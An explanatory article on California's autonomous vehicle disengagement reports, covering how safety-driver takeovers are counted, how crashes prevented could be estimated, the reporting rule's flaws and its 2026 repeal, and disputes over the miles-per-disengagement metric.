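# Autonomous vehicle disengagement reports and what they show about crashes prevented by safety drivers

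## What a disengagement is, and what it would mean for the human to have prevented a crash

A disengagement happens when a self-driving car's automated driving is switched off, usually because a person in the driver's seat takes the controls. Developers test these cars in ordinary traffic with that person on board, and from 2014 to 2026 California required companies testing on its roads to report disengagements every year to its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). Zhao, Salako and colleagues described disengagements as the most widely reported statistics about autonomous vehicles in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020). In the last reporting year, which ended in November 2025, test cars covered more than 9 million miles on California's public roads, according to the DMV press release *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million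 Test Miles* (2026). The DMV then ended the reports. Its officials wrote in the *Final Statement of Reasons* for the new rules that disengagement reporting "did not provide meaningful safety insights".

In some disengagements, the human probably prevented a crash. In others, the driver may only have felt uneasy, or a sensor may have failed on an empty street, and the car would have carried on safely or pulled up by itself. It is hard to tell how many takeovers, in which the human assumes control, prevented a crash that nothing else would have prevented.

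### Testing with a safety driver

The automated driving system is the hardware and software that steers, brakes, monitors the road and chooses manoeuvres without human input while it is engaged. California's 2026 rules, published in the DMV's *Order to Adopt*, reserve the term for Levels 3 to 5 on the scale of the engineering body SAE International. According to *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* (Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues, 2021), a Level 3 car drives itself for short periods, and a human must be ready when it signals for help. A Level 4 car needs no such help inside a limited area or set of conditions, and a Level 5 car would need none anywhere.

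While a system is under development, a safety driver sits behind the wheel. California's rules use the term "test driver"; Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, prefers "trained operator". Under the *Order to Adopt*, this person must monitor the road, the vehicle and the automated system, and must be able to take over immediately at any time. While the system is engaged, Waymo's operators watch and stay ready to act, but unlike ordinary drivers they do not navigate, plan a path or work the controls, according to *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020).

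The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's *AVSC Best Practice for In-Vehicle Fallback Test Driver Selection, Training, and Oversight* (2019), an industry guide, divides the test driver's job into anticipating a failure and controlling the car during one. Trainees start in a classroom, then move to a closed course, where instructors deliberately put the system into situations it cannot handle. Only then do they drive on public roads, under supervision. The guide recommends a second person in the car during early testing so that the driver can concentrate on safety. It also recommends a 15-minute break every two hours and bans personal phones. The group was worried about attention and observed that the work gets harder as the technology improves, because rarer failures mean the driver has to stay alert through longer stretches in which nothing happens.

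### The two ways automated driving ends

Either the system or the human can start a disengagement. In an automatic disengagement, the system detects a failure, or a situation in which it cannot choose an action, and hands control to the driver. In a manual disengagement, the driver decides to take over. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) divide California's data this way in their safety-assurance guidance for the British defence laboratory Dstl. Zhao and colleagues make the same distinction using the terms "passive" and "active". Some researchers add a category for faults that engineers inject on purpose, which the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium says should never be done on public roads.

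The causes of disengagements that companies reported to California in 2019 included failures to detect an object correctly, sun glare, construction zones, small debris in the road and, in one company's wording, "too big rain", according to Mutzenich and colleagues. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) summarises work by Boggs and colleagues, who found that humans had initiated a quarter of the disengagements they sampled. The same review puts the average time between the system's alert and the driver taking control at 0.83 to 0.87 seconds in reports from 2015 to 2017. At 35 miles per hour, a car covers about 13 metres in that time.

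Whether the driver or the system started a disengagement does not determine how dangerous the moment was. A system can detect a fault with no other vehicle in sight, and a driver can take over because the ride is uncomfortable. But who started it does affect what "without the human" means. Without a manual takeover, the system would have gone on driving as before, whereas an automatic disengagement leaves a car that has already detected a problem. Some systems can then bring the car to a stable stop by themselves, which engineers call a minimal risk condition, but stopping might be harmless on a side street and hazardous in fast traffic. Bloomfield and colleagues noted that simulations had been used to estimate how many manual disengagements would have ended in a collision, and that the automatic ones were harder to compare.

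The word "disengagement" is also used in different ways. California's rule counted a disengagement only where the technology failed or safety required the driver to take over. Schwall and colleagues at Waymo use the word for any time the technology is switched off, and say that only a "tiny fraction" of these cases are related to safety. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium stopped using the term after finding that people in the industry applied it even to the end of a planned test or a driver's rest break.

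### What else could have prevented the crash

Suppose a test car is drifting toward a cyclist when the safety driver grabs the wheel, and nobody is hurt. Without the takeover, the automated system might have steered back half a second later, or the cyclist might have braked. Even if neither had reacted, the car might have narrowly missed the cyclist. The takeover prevented a crash only if none of these things would have happened, so evidence that the safety driver prevented a crash has to rule out all three.

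A crash in Mountain View, California, in October 2018 shows why judging whether a safety driver prevented a crash requires asking what the automated system would have done. A Waymo test car was travelling at about 21 miles per hour when a car on its left began to move into its lane to get around a box truck. The safety driver took control and moved right. He had not seen a motorcycle that had just pulled out from behind the Waymo to pass on the right at about 28 miles per hour. The Waymo's rear bumper struck the motorcycle and injured the rider. In Waymo's *The very human challenge of safe driving* (2018), the company's chief executive wrote that the system had been tracking both vehicles and that, in a simulation, it slowed down, shifted slightly within its lane and hit nobody. If the simulation was accurate, the driver's intervention caused the crash and did not prevent another. However,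 Waymo ran the simulation itself, and the post does not explain how it reached the result.

Judging whether a takeover prevented a crash requires estimating how other road users would have behaved without it, because the recording shows only how they behaved after it. Schwall and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which a self-driving car slows for a pedestrian near a crosswalk, with another vehicle close behind. The safety driver sees that the pedestrian does not intend to cross, takes over and resumes speed, so the vehicle behind never needs to brake. If a simulation removes the takeover but keeps the following vehicle on its recorded path, the two vehicles collide. On a real street the driver behind would probably have braked, so an analyst who ignored that reaction would credit the safety driver with preventing a collision that was unlikely to happen.

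Zhao and colleagues point out that some dangerous situations go unnoticed by both the system and the driver and end harmlessly through "good luck". These cases are hard to measure because there is no takeover to report. They show that a dangerous situation does not always lead to a crash, even when nobody does anything about it.

Traffic researchers face a similar problem when they estimate crashes from conflicts, which are encounters that could lead to a crash. *Physical models of traffic safety at crossings* (2023) uses the simplest method, multiplying the probability of a conflict by a constant, with example values from one in a thousand down to one in a million. Those values are assumptions for ordinary traffic, and there is no particular reason to expect them to hold for takeovers, which drivers make when something looks wrong. But if the constant stays the same, crashes rise and fall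 in proportion to conflicts, so counting conflicts is enough. Disengagement counts could likewise stand in for prevented crashes, but only if the average takeover is equally dangerous at every company and in every year.

### Adding up the probabilities

Give each takeover a number i, and let p_i be the probability that a crash would have followed had the human not acted. The three alternatives to the human enter p_i as a product:

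p_i = (chance that the system does not correct itself in time) × (chance that, in that case, no other road user avoids the conflict) × (chance that, with nobody avoiding it, the paths still meet)

Suppose the system would have failed to recover one time in five, the other road user would have failed to react in half of those cases, and the two would have collided in half of the cases where both failed. Then p_i is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.05. Such a takeover could look frightening on video, even though nineteen times out of twenty there would have been no crash without it.

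The expected number of crashes had nobody taken over is the sum of all the p_i. To get the crashes prevented, subtract the crashes that happened anyway. With q_i for the probability of a crash when the human does take over:

expected crashes prevented = (p_1 + p_2 + … + p_n) − (q_1 + q_2 + … + q_n)

The subtraction accounts for crashes that takeovers caused. If Waymo's simulation was right, the Mountain View takeover had a p_i close to 0 and ended in a crash, so it counts as roughly minus one. If a takeover came too late and the crash would have happened either way, the two terms cancel and it counts as zero. A late takeover can still make a crash less severe. Schwall and colleagues describe two collisions after a disengagement that, according to their simulations, would have been moderately worse had the operator not disengaged. The sum leaves out this benefit because it counts crashes without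 weighing their severity.

Crashes after a takeover can be recorded, which makes that half of the formula easier to fill in. Crashes that a takeover prevented never happened, so their probability has to come from a simulation, a comparison or a judgement. A count of takeovers gives n, the number of terms in the sum, but not the size of those terms.

In an invented example of how far that can mislead, Company A has 100 takeovers in a year, each with a p of 0.001, and Company B has 5, each with a p of 0.5. No takeover ends in a crash.

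| | Takeovers | p for each | Expected crashes prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 100 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| Company B | 5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

Suppose companies A and B each drive 100,000 miles. A has one disengagement every 1,000 miles and B has one every 20,000, so B looks twenty times better in the usual ranking by miles per disengagement. But B's safety drivers prevent a crash about every 40,000 miles, while A's prevent one about every million miles. B's drivers therefore prevent about 25 times as many crashes over the same distance, and without safety drivers B's cars would be the more dangerous ones.

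These are expected values, so the actual number in a single year could differ. If the takeovers are independent, there is about a 10 percent chance that company A's drivers prevented at least one crash, and a 3 percent chance that company B's prevented none. Takeovers can also differ this much within one company. If the two fleets were merged, the combined company would have 105 takeovers, and 5 of them would account for 96 percent of the expected prevented crashes. Real fleets may be even more lopsided. Schwall and colleagues found no simulated contact in more than 99.9 percent of Waymo's disengagements, counting any switch-off as a disengagement. With data like that, an average over all takeovers is close to useless, and an estimate of prevented crashes depends almost entirely on finding the few takeovers with a large p.

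### Precautionary, safety-critical and crash-preventing takeovers

A takeover is precautionary if the driver acts out of doubt, courtesy or comfort and the car would probably have handled the situation. Its p is close to zero. A takeover is safety-critical if there was a real risk of a crash, even if a crash was not certain. It is crash-preventing if a crash would have happened without it. Company B's five takeovers are all safety-critical, and on average two or three of them are crash-preventing, but nobody in the cars could have told which.

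People do not reliably classify takeovers the same way, even when they know the details. In the official collision report on the Mountain View crash, Waymo (2018) wrote that the driver had taken manual control "out of an abundance of caution", which sounds precautionary. The chief executive wrote in a post that the driver had reacted quickly to avoid what he thought would be a collision, which sounds safety-critical. Both descriptions may be honest, since the report fits what the company later believed about the risk and the post fits what the driver believed at the time.

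Good training makes it even harder to tell which takeovers prevented a crash. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium wants drivers to expect the system to fail and to take control before a situation becomes unsafe. Such a driver steps in while the system still has time to recover and other road users still have time to react. Many takeovers will therefore have a low p, and the ones that did prevent a crash will look much like the rest. The evidence would be clearer if drivers waited longer, but there would also be more crashes, so no responsible company would ask them to wait.

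Evidence about p_i comes from the companies' official filings and the statistical studies based on them, simulations of what would have happened without the takeover, second-by-second recordings, and crash records of cars with and without a safety driver. The filings are the longest public series, but they mostly give the number of takeovers, so estimates of each p_i have to come largely from the other sources.

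## What California required companies to report, 2014 to 2026

A 2012 law, Senate Bill 1298, allowed testing of self-driving cars on California's public roads and left the detailed rules to the DMV. In 2013, while the DMV was drafting them, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, encouraged states to collect data on test vehicles. It suggested recording crashes and cases in which the system prompts the driver to take control because it has failed or cannot function in the conditions. The DMV later cited this advice to explain why it collected disengagement reports.

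The reporting rule took effect on 16 September 2014 as section 227.46 of the state's motor vehicle regulations. In April 2018, when California began to allow testing with nobody in the driver's seat, the DMV amended the rule and moved it to section 227.50. The DMV repealed it on 28 April 2026.

### What counted as a disengagement

Companies did not have to report every switch-off. Under *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* in the California Code of Regulations, a disengagement was a deactivation of the autonomous mode in one of these circumstances:

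- **Failure:** "when a failure of the autonomous technology is detected".
- **Safety:** when the safe operation of the vehicle requires the test driver to disengage the autonomous mode and "take immediate manual control of the vehicle".
- **Driverless cars:** when the safety of the vehicle, its occupants or the public requires someone to deactivate the technology. The DMV added this clause for cars with no test driver.

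The section did not define "failure". If the software mistook a plastic bag for a solid obstacle and braked hard while every component worked as designed, one company could call that a failure of the technology and another could call it a limitation. The rule also did not specify who or what had to detect the failure, or when. It could have been the system at the time or an engineer reading the logs a week later.

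Whether the safety clause applied depended on the meaning of "requires". A driver who takes over out of doubt knows only how the situation looked from the seat. The company can later study the recording, conclude that the car would have coped, and decide that safety did not require the takeover. The rule did not settle whether the driver's view or the company's should count, so two companies could treat the same takeover differently and both comply. The word "immediate" was also ambiguous. If a driver sees roadworks two blocks ahead and calmly takes the wheel, it is debatable whether safety required immediate control.

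The Robot Report, a trade publication, wrote in its account of the 2023 filings that each company decides for itself what counts as a disengagement. The DMV did enforce the filing requirement, and it moved to suspend Pegasus Technology Holdings' permit when the company sent in no report that year.

Disengagement rates varied widely in the first filings. According to Collision Repair, Mercedes-Benz reported 1,031 disengagements in 1,738 miles, or one every 1.7 miles. The parts maker Delphi reported 405 in 16,662 miles, or one every 41 miles, and Volkswagen had a similar rate. Tesla reported none and did not give its mileage. Better technology, easier roads and a different reading of the rule may each explain part of the 24-fold gap between Mercedes-Benz and Delphi, but the totals don't show how much.

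In 2019 two AAA motoring clubs asked the California DMV to give companies more direction, for example by sorting the causes of disengagements into categories, so that people could follow the data over time and compare manufacturers. The DMV replied that its reporting form was already as specific as they wanted. The rule set fixed choices for the type of road and for who had started the disengagement, but companies described the cause in their own words.

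### What an entry contained

Companies filed once a year, by 1 January, for the twelve months to 30 November. A newcomer's first report ran from the date of its permit to 30 November of the following year, so it could cover almost two years. Under the version of the rule in force from 2018, the California Code of Regulations required the following about disengagements:

- whether the car was capable of operating without a driver, and whether it had one at the time;
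- the type of place (interstate, freeway, highway, rural road, street or parking facility);
- who initiated the disengagement (the technology, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger);
- the facts that caused it, such as weather, traffic, construction or a collision, in language a non-technical person could understand.

The DMV's form also had a column for the date. Companies separately reported how many miles each car drove in autonomous mode each month. These figures made it possible to calculate miles per disengagement.

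Until 2018 the rule also required companies to report how long the driver took to assume control after the system raised an alert. The sub-second averages mentioned earlier come from these figures. This reaction time can't be measured when the driver acts without an alert, so the figures provided little information about cases where a human noticed a danger that the system had missed.

The rule never required companies to report the car's speed, its distance from other road users, any video or sensor recording, or an estimate of what would have happened without the takeover. Suppose a company reported that its test driver took over on a street because "the vehicle did not yield to a cyclist". The cyclist could have been two metres away or forty. The car could have been travelling at 5 miles per hour or 35, and it may already have begun to brake.

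A reader therefore cannot estimate any of the three chances that make up p, the probability that a crash would have followed. Whether the paths would have met depends on positions and speeds. Whether the system would have corrected itself depends on what the software was planning, and whether the cyclist would have avoided the car depends partly on whether the cyclist had seen it. Test cars record much of this, and engineers use it to diagnose faults, but the companies did not have to report it. The entries are still useful for finding candidates, because a driver-initiated takeover involving a cyclist is more likely to be a prevented crash than a software fault in a car park is, but they do not show which candidates were close calls.

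### The last full year

The final full release came out on 20 February 2026 and covered December 2024 to November 2025. Of the more than 9 million test miles in that period, 4.192 million were driverless, according to *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a California State Assembly briefing paper for a hearing on the new rules. The previous year's total was 4,498,066 miles, of which 552,895 were driverless, according to the California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025). Driverless test miles therefore grew more than sevenfold in a year, while test miles with a safety driver grew from 3.9 million to roughly 5 million.

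Driverless cars have nobody on board to take over, so their 4.192 million miles include no takeovers by safety drivers and no crashes that safety drivers prevented. Dividing all 9 million miles by all reported disengagements would therefore make takeovers by safety drivers look about half as frequent as they were.

A few companies did most of the driving. Consumer Watchdog, a California advocacy group, published these figures from the DMV's 2025 data:

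| Company | Test miles |
|---|---|
| Waymo | 3,346,709 |
| Zoox | 1,213,646 |
| Nuro | 157,561 |

The three figures add up to 4.7 million miles, close to the total for testing with a safety driver, so they appear to leave out driverless testing. Nuro reported 244 disengagements, or one every 646 miles, compared with 103 disengagements the year before. Waymo and Zoox improved their rates. Consumer Watchdog took Nuro's numbers as a bad sign for the robotaxi service Nuro was preparing with Uber and the carmaker Lucid.

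The count is weak evidence for that conclusion. Nuro's cars may have driven worse in 2025, but they may also have moved to harder streets, or Nuro may have told its drivers to step in earlier. The California DMV warned in its release that the reports "are not designed for comparative analysis across companies".

### Driving that the reports left out

The reports covered only tests of Level 3 or higher systems on public roads in California. According to the California DMV, companies did not have to include simulations or tests on private roads or in other states. They also did not have to report disengagements in commercial service under a deployment permit, which a company needs once it has finished testing.

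By the end of the period, deployment was by far the largest of these gaps on California roads. The California State Assembly put Waymo's total driving from 2023 to the third quarter of 2025 at 61.5 million miles, 32.3 million of them with passengers. All companies' test cars drove only about 23 million miles in the three reporting years that span those dates. Even if Waymo had driven all of those test miles, the reports would have left out at least 37 million of its miles.

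Waymo's commercial cars run without a safety driver, so disengagement reports on them would have provided little information about takeovers from the driver's seat. But omitting these cars makes a company's disengagement rates harder to compare over time. When a service is good enough to deploy, its miles drop out of the reports, and the remaining testing may involve newer software or unfamiliar areas. A company could then report more frequent disengagements while its cars as a whole were getting safer.

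A 2024 bill by Assemblymember Matt Haney, AB 3061, would have made companies report collisions and disengagements whether a vehicle was in testing or deployment, according to the bill summary on LegiPlex. Under the amended text on LegiScan, companies would still have reported annually, described each disengagement in plain language and stated who initiated it. Instead of the type of road, they would have given latitude and longitude to five decimal places, which locates an event to within about a metre. From 2028 the DMV would also have had to publish the reports in machine-readable form. With exact locations, researchers could have checked whether takeovers clustered at junctions with a history of crashes. The bill did not require speeds, distances or recordings either, so the reports would not have shown how close a takeover came to a crash.

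The bill passed the Senate by 31 votes to 7 and the Assembly by 65 to 4, according to LegiScan's *Votes*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 27 September 2024. He supported the bill's intent but called its timeline "infeasible" for the DMV, which would have had to start receiving reports in July 2025. His veto message, printed in the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024), also said that the DMV had just released draft regulations that would address many of the same concerns. Nineteen months later, the final version of those regulations abolished the disengagement reports that the bill would have extended.

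### How the repeal came about

The DMV published its first draft of the new rules on 30 August 2024 and opened the formal rulemaking process on 25 April 2025. The April draft defined a new term, "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure", but only in the article on deployed vehicles. The "dynamic driving task" is the moment-to-moment work of driving, such as steering, braking and watching the road. After a comment period and a public hearing in June 2025, the DMV issued a revised text in December that added the term to the article on testing, where reports of such failures would replace disengagement reports.

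The California DMV wrote in its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* that stakeholders had asked for the change to avoid "potentially burdensome or resource intensive overreporting of routine, non-safety deactivations", and it agreed with them. It did not name them there, but opposition to the old reports went back years. In comments on an earlier draft, the RSI Coalition (2017) had argued that disengagement reporting was unrelated to safe operation and beyond the DMV's legal authority. Claims Journal (2020) reported that companies testing the technology questioned the value of the data, but also that the public had no other standardised measure of the technology in the United States.

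The DMV adopted the new rules on 28 April 2026. In its announcement, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the California DMV presented the new data requirements as a modernisation built on new safety metrics. A memo to manufacturers, the California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026), sets out who files what:

| Report | Testing with a safety driver | Driverless testing | Deployment |
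|---|---|---|---|
| System failures | Monthly | None | Quarterly, Level 3 only |
| Hard braking | Monthly | Monthly | None |
| Immobilised vehicles | None | Monthly | Quarterly, Levels 4 and 5 |
| Collisions | Within 5 days, then updates and monthly | Same | Same |
| Mileage | Monthly | Monthly | Quarterly |

Monthly reporting was to begin on 26 August 2026, and the first quarterly reports were due by 30 September. The memo sets deadlines for companies to file reports but none for the DMV to publish them. The rules may change again. The law firm Covington noted that the new duties overlap with federal crash reporting and that the California Teamsters, the truck drivers' union, had promised legal action against the regulations.

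Several of the new reports are more precise than anything in the old series. A braking event, for example, means that the car slows by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 miles per hour) while decelerating at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second. That threshold leaves almost nothing to interpretation, unlike the phrase "safe operation requires". The company must also report the location and the type of object that triggered the braking, according to the California State Assembly.

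The hard-braking reports are of limited use for judging safety drivers. They cover braking in autonomous mode, so they seem to exclude cases where a safety driver takes over and then brakes hard to avoid a pedestrian. They also cover only roads with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more, which excludes ordinary residential streets. Immobilisation reports cover only driverless vehicles that get stuck in a traffic lane. Apart from collisions, the new data can therefore include a safety driver's takeover only if it was a response to a system failure.

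### Did the old rule cover routine disengagements?

In its final explanation of the repeal, the California DMV wrote that the old section had required companies to report "any deactivation of autonomous mode, including precautionary or routine interventions". It argued that the reports had therefore not given meaningful safety insights, and that the new ones would reflect real performance problems and leave out "operational decisions or conservative safety practices".

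That description does not match the rule, which covered only deactivations that followed a detected failure or that safety required. It also contradicts what the DMV wrote when it adopted the definition. In its 2016 filing, Waymo quoted the DMV as saying the wording was "necessary to ensure that manufacturers are not reporting each common or routine disengagement". Waymo added that its cars switched in and out of autonomous mode many times a day, and it used the DMV's definition to decide which of these switches it had to report. In February 2026, two months before the repeal, the DMV still described the reports as covering cases in which a safety driver took control because of a technology failure or "other concern".

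The broader reading dates back to at least May 2014, before the rule took effect, when Automotive Fleet wrote that manufacturers would have to report "any situation where the autonomous technology disengages during operation". Some companies may have followed that reading to be safe. The DMV may also have been thinking of the reports it actually received over the years, and it has a point about precautionary takeovers. A driver who takes over because a situation looks dangerous can reasonably believe that safety requires it, so many such takeovers were probably reported.

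But if overreporting was the problem, the DMV could have clarified when safety "requires" a takeover, or asked companies to label precautionary takeovers. The AAA clubs had asked for more consistent reporting seven years earlier. The DMV's view of the data had also changed since 2019, when it told the transport agencies of San Francisco and Los Angeles that the data it collected was consistent with its duty to obtain the information needed to ensure that the vehicles were safe.

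The DMV's description of the old rule is harder to defend than its conclusion that the reports offered little insight into safety. They offered little mainly because they lacked speeds and distances, and removing the routine entries would not have added those.

### A car that works properly but drives badly

The new rule requires a report when a test driver takes over in response to a system failure. The California State Assembly defines a system failure as a malfunction in the automated driving system or another vehicle system that prevents the automated system from reliably doing its part of the driving "on a sustained basis". This includes situations in which the system's performance is "degraded or inhibited".

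A test car might pull out because its software wrongly predicts that a cyclist will stop, and the safety driver might brake just in time. The old rule clearly required a report, because safety required the driver to take immediate control. Whether the new rule requires one is doubtful. The car's sensors and computers are all working, and it could have driven on normally a second later, so it is hard to describe the error as a malfunction that stops the car from driving reliably on a sustained basis. A company could report the error on the grounds that the system's performance was degraded, or leave it out on the grounds that the system made a mistake without malfunctioning.

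The DMV's explanation of the rule points in both directions. It wrote that the new reports would give it a focused picture of "safety-relevant and safety-critical incidents", which surely ought to include a narrowly avoided cyclist. But it also wrote that the requirement applies only where the driver responds to a system failure, and described that failure as "a malfunction or degradation". The narrower reading fits the wording better. Applied to some typical takeovers, the two rules compare as follows:

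| Takeover | Old rule | New rule | Probable risk without the takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| A main sensor stops working on an empty street | Report | Report | Very low |
| A working car misjudges a cyclist and pulls out | Report | Doubtful | Possibly high |
| The driver has doubts, but the car would have coped | Up to the company | No report | Very low |
| The driver ends a planned test | No report | No report | None |

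The second row is the most important for the question of prevented crashes. A system that has misjudged a cyclist has detected no fault, so it will not alert the driver or begin to stop by itself. The new rule may therefore not cover some of the takeovers most likely to have prevented a crash, though it still requires a report for a sensor fault on an empty street.

The 2018 Mountain View crash would also be a difficult case under the new rule because, by Waymo's account, the automated system was working properly when the driver took over. Waymo would still have to report the collision to the DMV, but if the motorcyclist had been neither hit nor hurt, the same takeover would probably not appear in the new data.

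## Which takeovers the reports mix together, and the dispute over the rate

Every entry in a California filing counted as one disengagement, whatever had happened on the road. Templeton (2021), in *California Disengagement Reports reveal tidbits*, listed the events that companies might count. Brad Templeton, a consultant who worked on Google's self-driving cars until 2013, distinguished:

- **Safety interventions:** without the driver there would have been a collision, a breach of traffic law or another safety incident.
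- **Precautionary interventions:** the driver feared a danger, but the car would have handled it.
- **Software interventions:** the system detected a fault and asked the driver to take over, just to be safe.
- **Traffic interventions:** the car was hesitating or holding others up, and the driver took over out of courtesy, with no risk to anyone.
- **General interventions:** the driver took a break, ended a shift or reached a road that the car could not handle.

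Even some safety interventions don't prevent a crash, such as when a driver stops the car from running a red light at an empty junction. California's rule should have kept most traffic and general interventions out of the reports, but companies decided for themselves when safety "required" a takeover.

### What the entries looked like

Waymo (2016) reported 124 disengagements for that year. Each entry lists the month, the type of road, a label for who noticed the problem ("Failure Detection" for the system, "Safe Operation" for the driver) and a stock phrase for the cause. The listed cause was a "software discrepancy" in 51 entries, an "unwanted maneuver of the vehicle" in 30, a "perception discrepancy" in 20, a "recklessly behaving road user" in 10 and a wrong prediction of what other road users would do in 6. The other seven concerned weather, construction, emergency vehicles and debris.

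Takeovers prompted by the car's wrong predictions are good candidates for true safety interventions. In one from January 2016, the driver took over on a street because of "incorrect behavior prediction of other traffic participants". The entry does not identify those participants or record how close they were to the car.

Delphi's first filing included roughly 400 takeovers, 28 of which were precautionary because pedestrians or cyclists were nearby, according to ITS International's *Autonomous car data released*. This is more informative than Waymo's phrasing because it at least identifies who was at risk. However, "precautionary" describes why the driver acted, not whether the car would have coped, and in some of those 28 cases a pedestrian or cyclist may have been in real danger.

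Software alarms are easier to spot, because Waymo labelled them as failure detections and gave the driver's reaction time. One entry from March 2016 records a software discrepancy and a reaction time of 1.7 seconds. Waymo explained that such alarms could come from a broken wire between the main and backup computers, or from odd readings of the car's position or acceleration, but the entry does not identify the cause. Waymo also used "software discrepancy" for some takeovers that the driver started, so the phrase alone does not show whether the computer detected its own fault or a person spotted a mistake. In Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019), Templeton explained that software constantly checks itself and usually handles a failed check without trouble, but that teams prefer to hand over to the driver during testing.

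Companies mostly leave courtesy takeovers out of their reports. Waymo left out many thousands of routine switch-offs a year, and its drivers' reasons for taking over included a more comfortable ride and smoother traffic flow. TechYes' *California dmv self driving car disengagement report 2018* describes a Cruise driver who took over to avoid blocking a crosswalk, and the car ran a red light. Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company, left the episode out of its report. Other takeovers are hard to classify even in principle. Nissan's drivers took over 106 times in 1,485 miles, often to avoid a rear-end collision, ITS International reported. If a test car is moving slowly and its driver takes over to speed up for the traffic behind, the takeover may be a courtesy, or it may prevent a crash.

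Some companies reported events that the rule did not require them to report. Bosch filed 625 disengagements in its first report and described all of them as planned technology tests. In *California publishes robocar "intervention" reports*, Templeton noted that Cruise had also labelled most of its entries "planned" and had apparently left out the unplanned ones it should have reported.

The descriptions did not become much more useful with time. *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)* (Khan, LeMaster and Najm, 2024), a study for the US Department of Transportation, analysed all 14,778 disengagements reported for 2022 and 2023. It found only 542 distinct descriptions, so each was used about 27 times on average. Apple filed about 62 percent of the entries, and Automotive Fleet had already found Apple's descriptions vaguer than Waymo's in the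 2018 reports.

Khan and colleagues found that human drivers started 86 percent of the disengagements, in many cases out of caution, because they had instructions to take over if they had any doubt. The researchers also sorted the entries by the part of the driving system that fell short. The most common was prediction of other road users' behaviour, at 24 percent, followed by planning, at 21 percent. These categories can help engineers decide what to fix, but they are of little help in finding prevented crashes, because a wrong prediction can be harmless or deadly.

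### Objections to the rate

Journalists and investors divided miles by disengagements and ranked the companies. The companies objected most to using this rate to measure how soon a car could drive without a human. In January 2020 Kyle Vogt, Cruise's co-founder and technology chief, called that idea a myth, Claims Journal reported. He wrote that Cruise's drivers sometimes took over as a courtesy, or reacted cautiously to something the car could have handled, according to Jalopnik's *Cruise CTO Says Safety Reporting For Self-Driving Cars Is Broken*. He compared this to sitting in the back of a human-driven car and feeling the urge to grab the wheel. He also accused companies of keeping disengagements down by choosing demonstration routes without cyclists, pedestrians or awkward manoeuvres.

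Waymo joined the criticism a month later, saying that the metric "does not provide relevant insights", as Reuters reported. But in *Accelerating pace of learning* (2017), Waymo had presented its fall from 0.8 to 0.2 disengagements per thousand miles as a marked improvement in its technology, and Waymo (2019) announced that it had halved the rate again, to one every 11,017 miles. Cruise publicised a figure of 28,520 miles per disengagement in February 2021, a year after Vogt's post, according to The Robot Report. Both companies evidently considered the rate meaningful enough to publicise. Neither was objecting to hide a bad year, however, since Waymo had just improved to 13,219 miles per disengagement and Cruise had more than doubled its distance to 12,221.

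In *Defining Progress in 2020*, Chris Urmson, then chief executive of the self-driving company Aurora, explained how the rate can mislead even within one company (Urmson, 2020). He separated "reactionary" disengagements, where the driver dislikes or fears what the car is doing, from "policy" disengagements, where the driver takes over because Aurora has not yet taught the car to handle the situation. Aurora's drivers once took over before every left turn across oncoming traffic. When the company let the cars attempt these turns, those takeovers disappeared from the count, although the cars were now doing something more dangerous. Policy takeovers also provide almost no evidence about prevented crashes, because the driver takes over before the car has tried the maneuver or anything has gone wrong.

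Aurora's rate fell only slightly in 2019, from 11.5 to 10.6 disengagements per thousand miles. But Urmson (2020) reported in *Aurora’s 2019 California DMV Disengagement Report* that in a typical mile its cars met about three times as many vehicles as the year before and nearly ten times as many pedestrians. If those figures are right, the software had probably improved a good deal. The sample was small, though. Hawkins reported in *Everyone hates California’s self-driving car reports* that Aurora drove only 13,429 miles autonomously and that a single software issue caused a quarter of its 142 disengagements. That issue raised the rate by a third.

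Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, thought comparing companies was "worse than meaningless" because it created perverse incentives. He told Hawkins that a company could look good by registering in California and never testing there, and even better by driving easy freeway miles in California and doing its real testing elsewhere.

The mix of roads could change the rate a lot. Suppose a company drives 10,000 miles in a city with 10 disengagements, or one every 1,000 miles. It then adds 90,000 miles on quiet freeways, with two more disengagements. Its rate is now one every 8,333 miles, although the car is no better. Readers could not have detected this from the DMV's data, because companies gave the type of road for each disengagement but not for the miles they drove.

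There is little evidence that companies did this on purpose, but a lot of testing took place out of public view. Waymo drove 352,545 autonomous miles in California in 2017 and nearly two million nationwide, according to Bigelow's *What We Can Learn About Autonomous Progress From California Disengagement Reports* (2018). Claims Journal reported that Arizona and Florida attracted testing partly because they did not require disclosure.

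The critics also included a former Uber manager named Miller, who was not an executive defending a company's figure. He warned Uber about its safety drivers' training five days before one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. He later called miles per disengagement a bad measure of progress that was "not meaningful in terms of safety", according to The Truth About Cars' *Uber Whistleblower* (2019).

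### The pressure not to intervene

Philip Koopman, a self-driving car safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, pointed out that some safety drivers are more cautious than others, so two drivers in identical cars on the same route can produce different disengagement rates. A published ranking therefore favours companies that let borderline cases go over those that tell their drivers to step in early. Koopman imagined a test car about to run a red light late at night. The driver knows that the company wants good numbers, sees no cross traffic and lets the car continue. The car runs the light without crashing, and the company has no disengagement to report.

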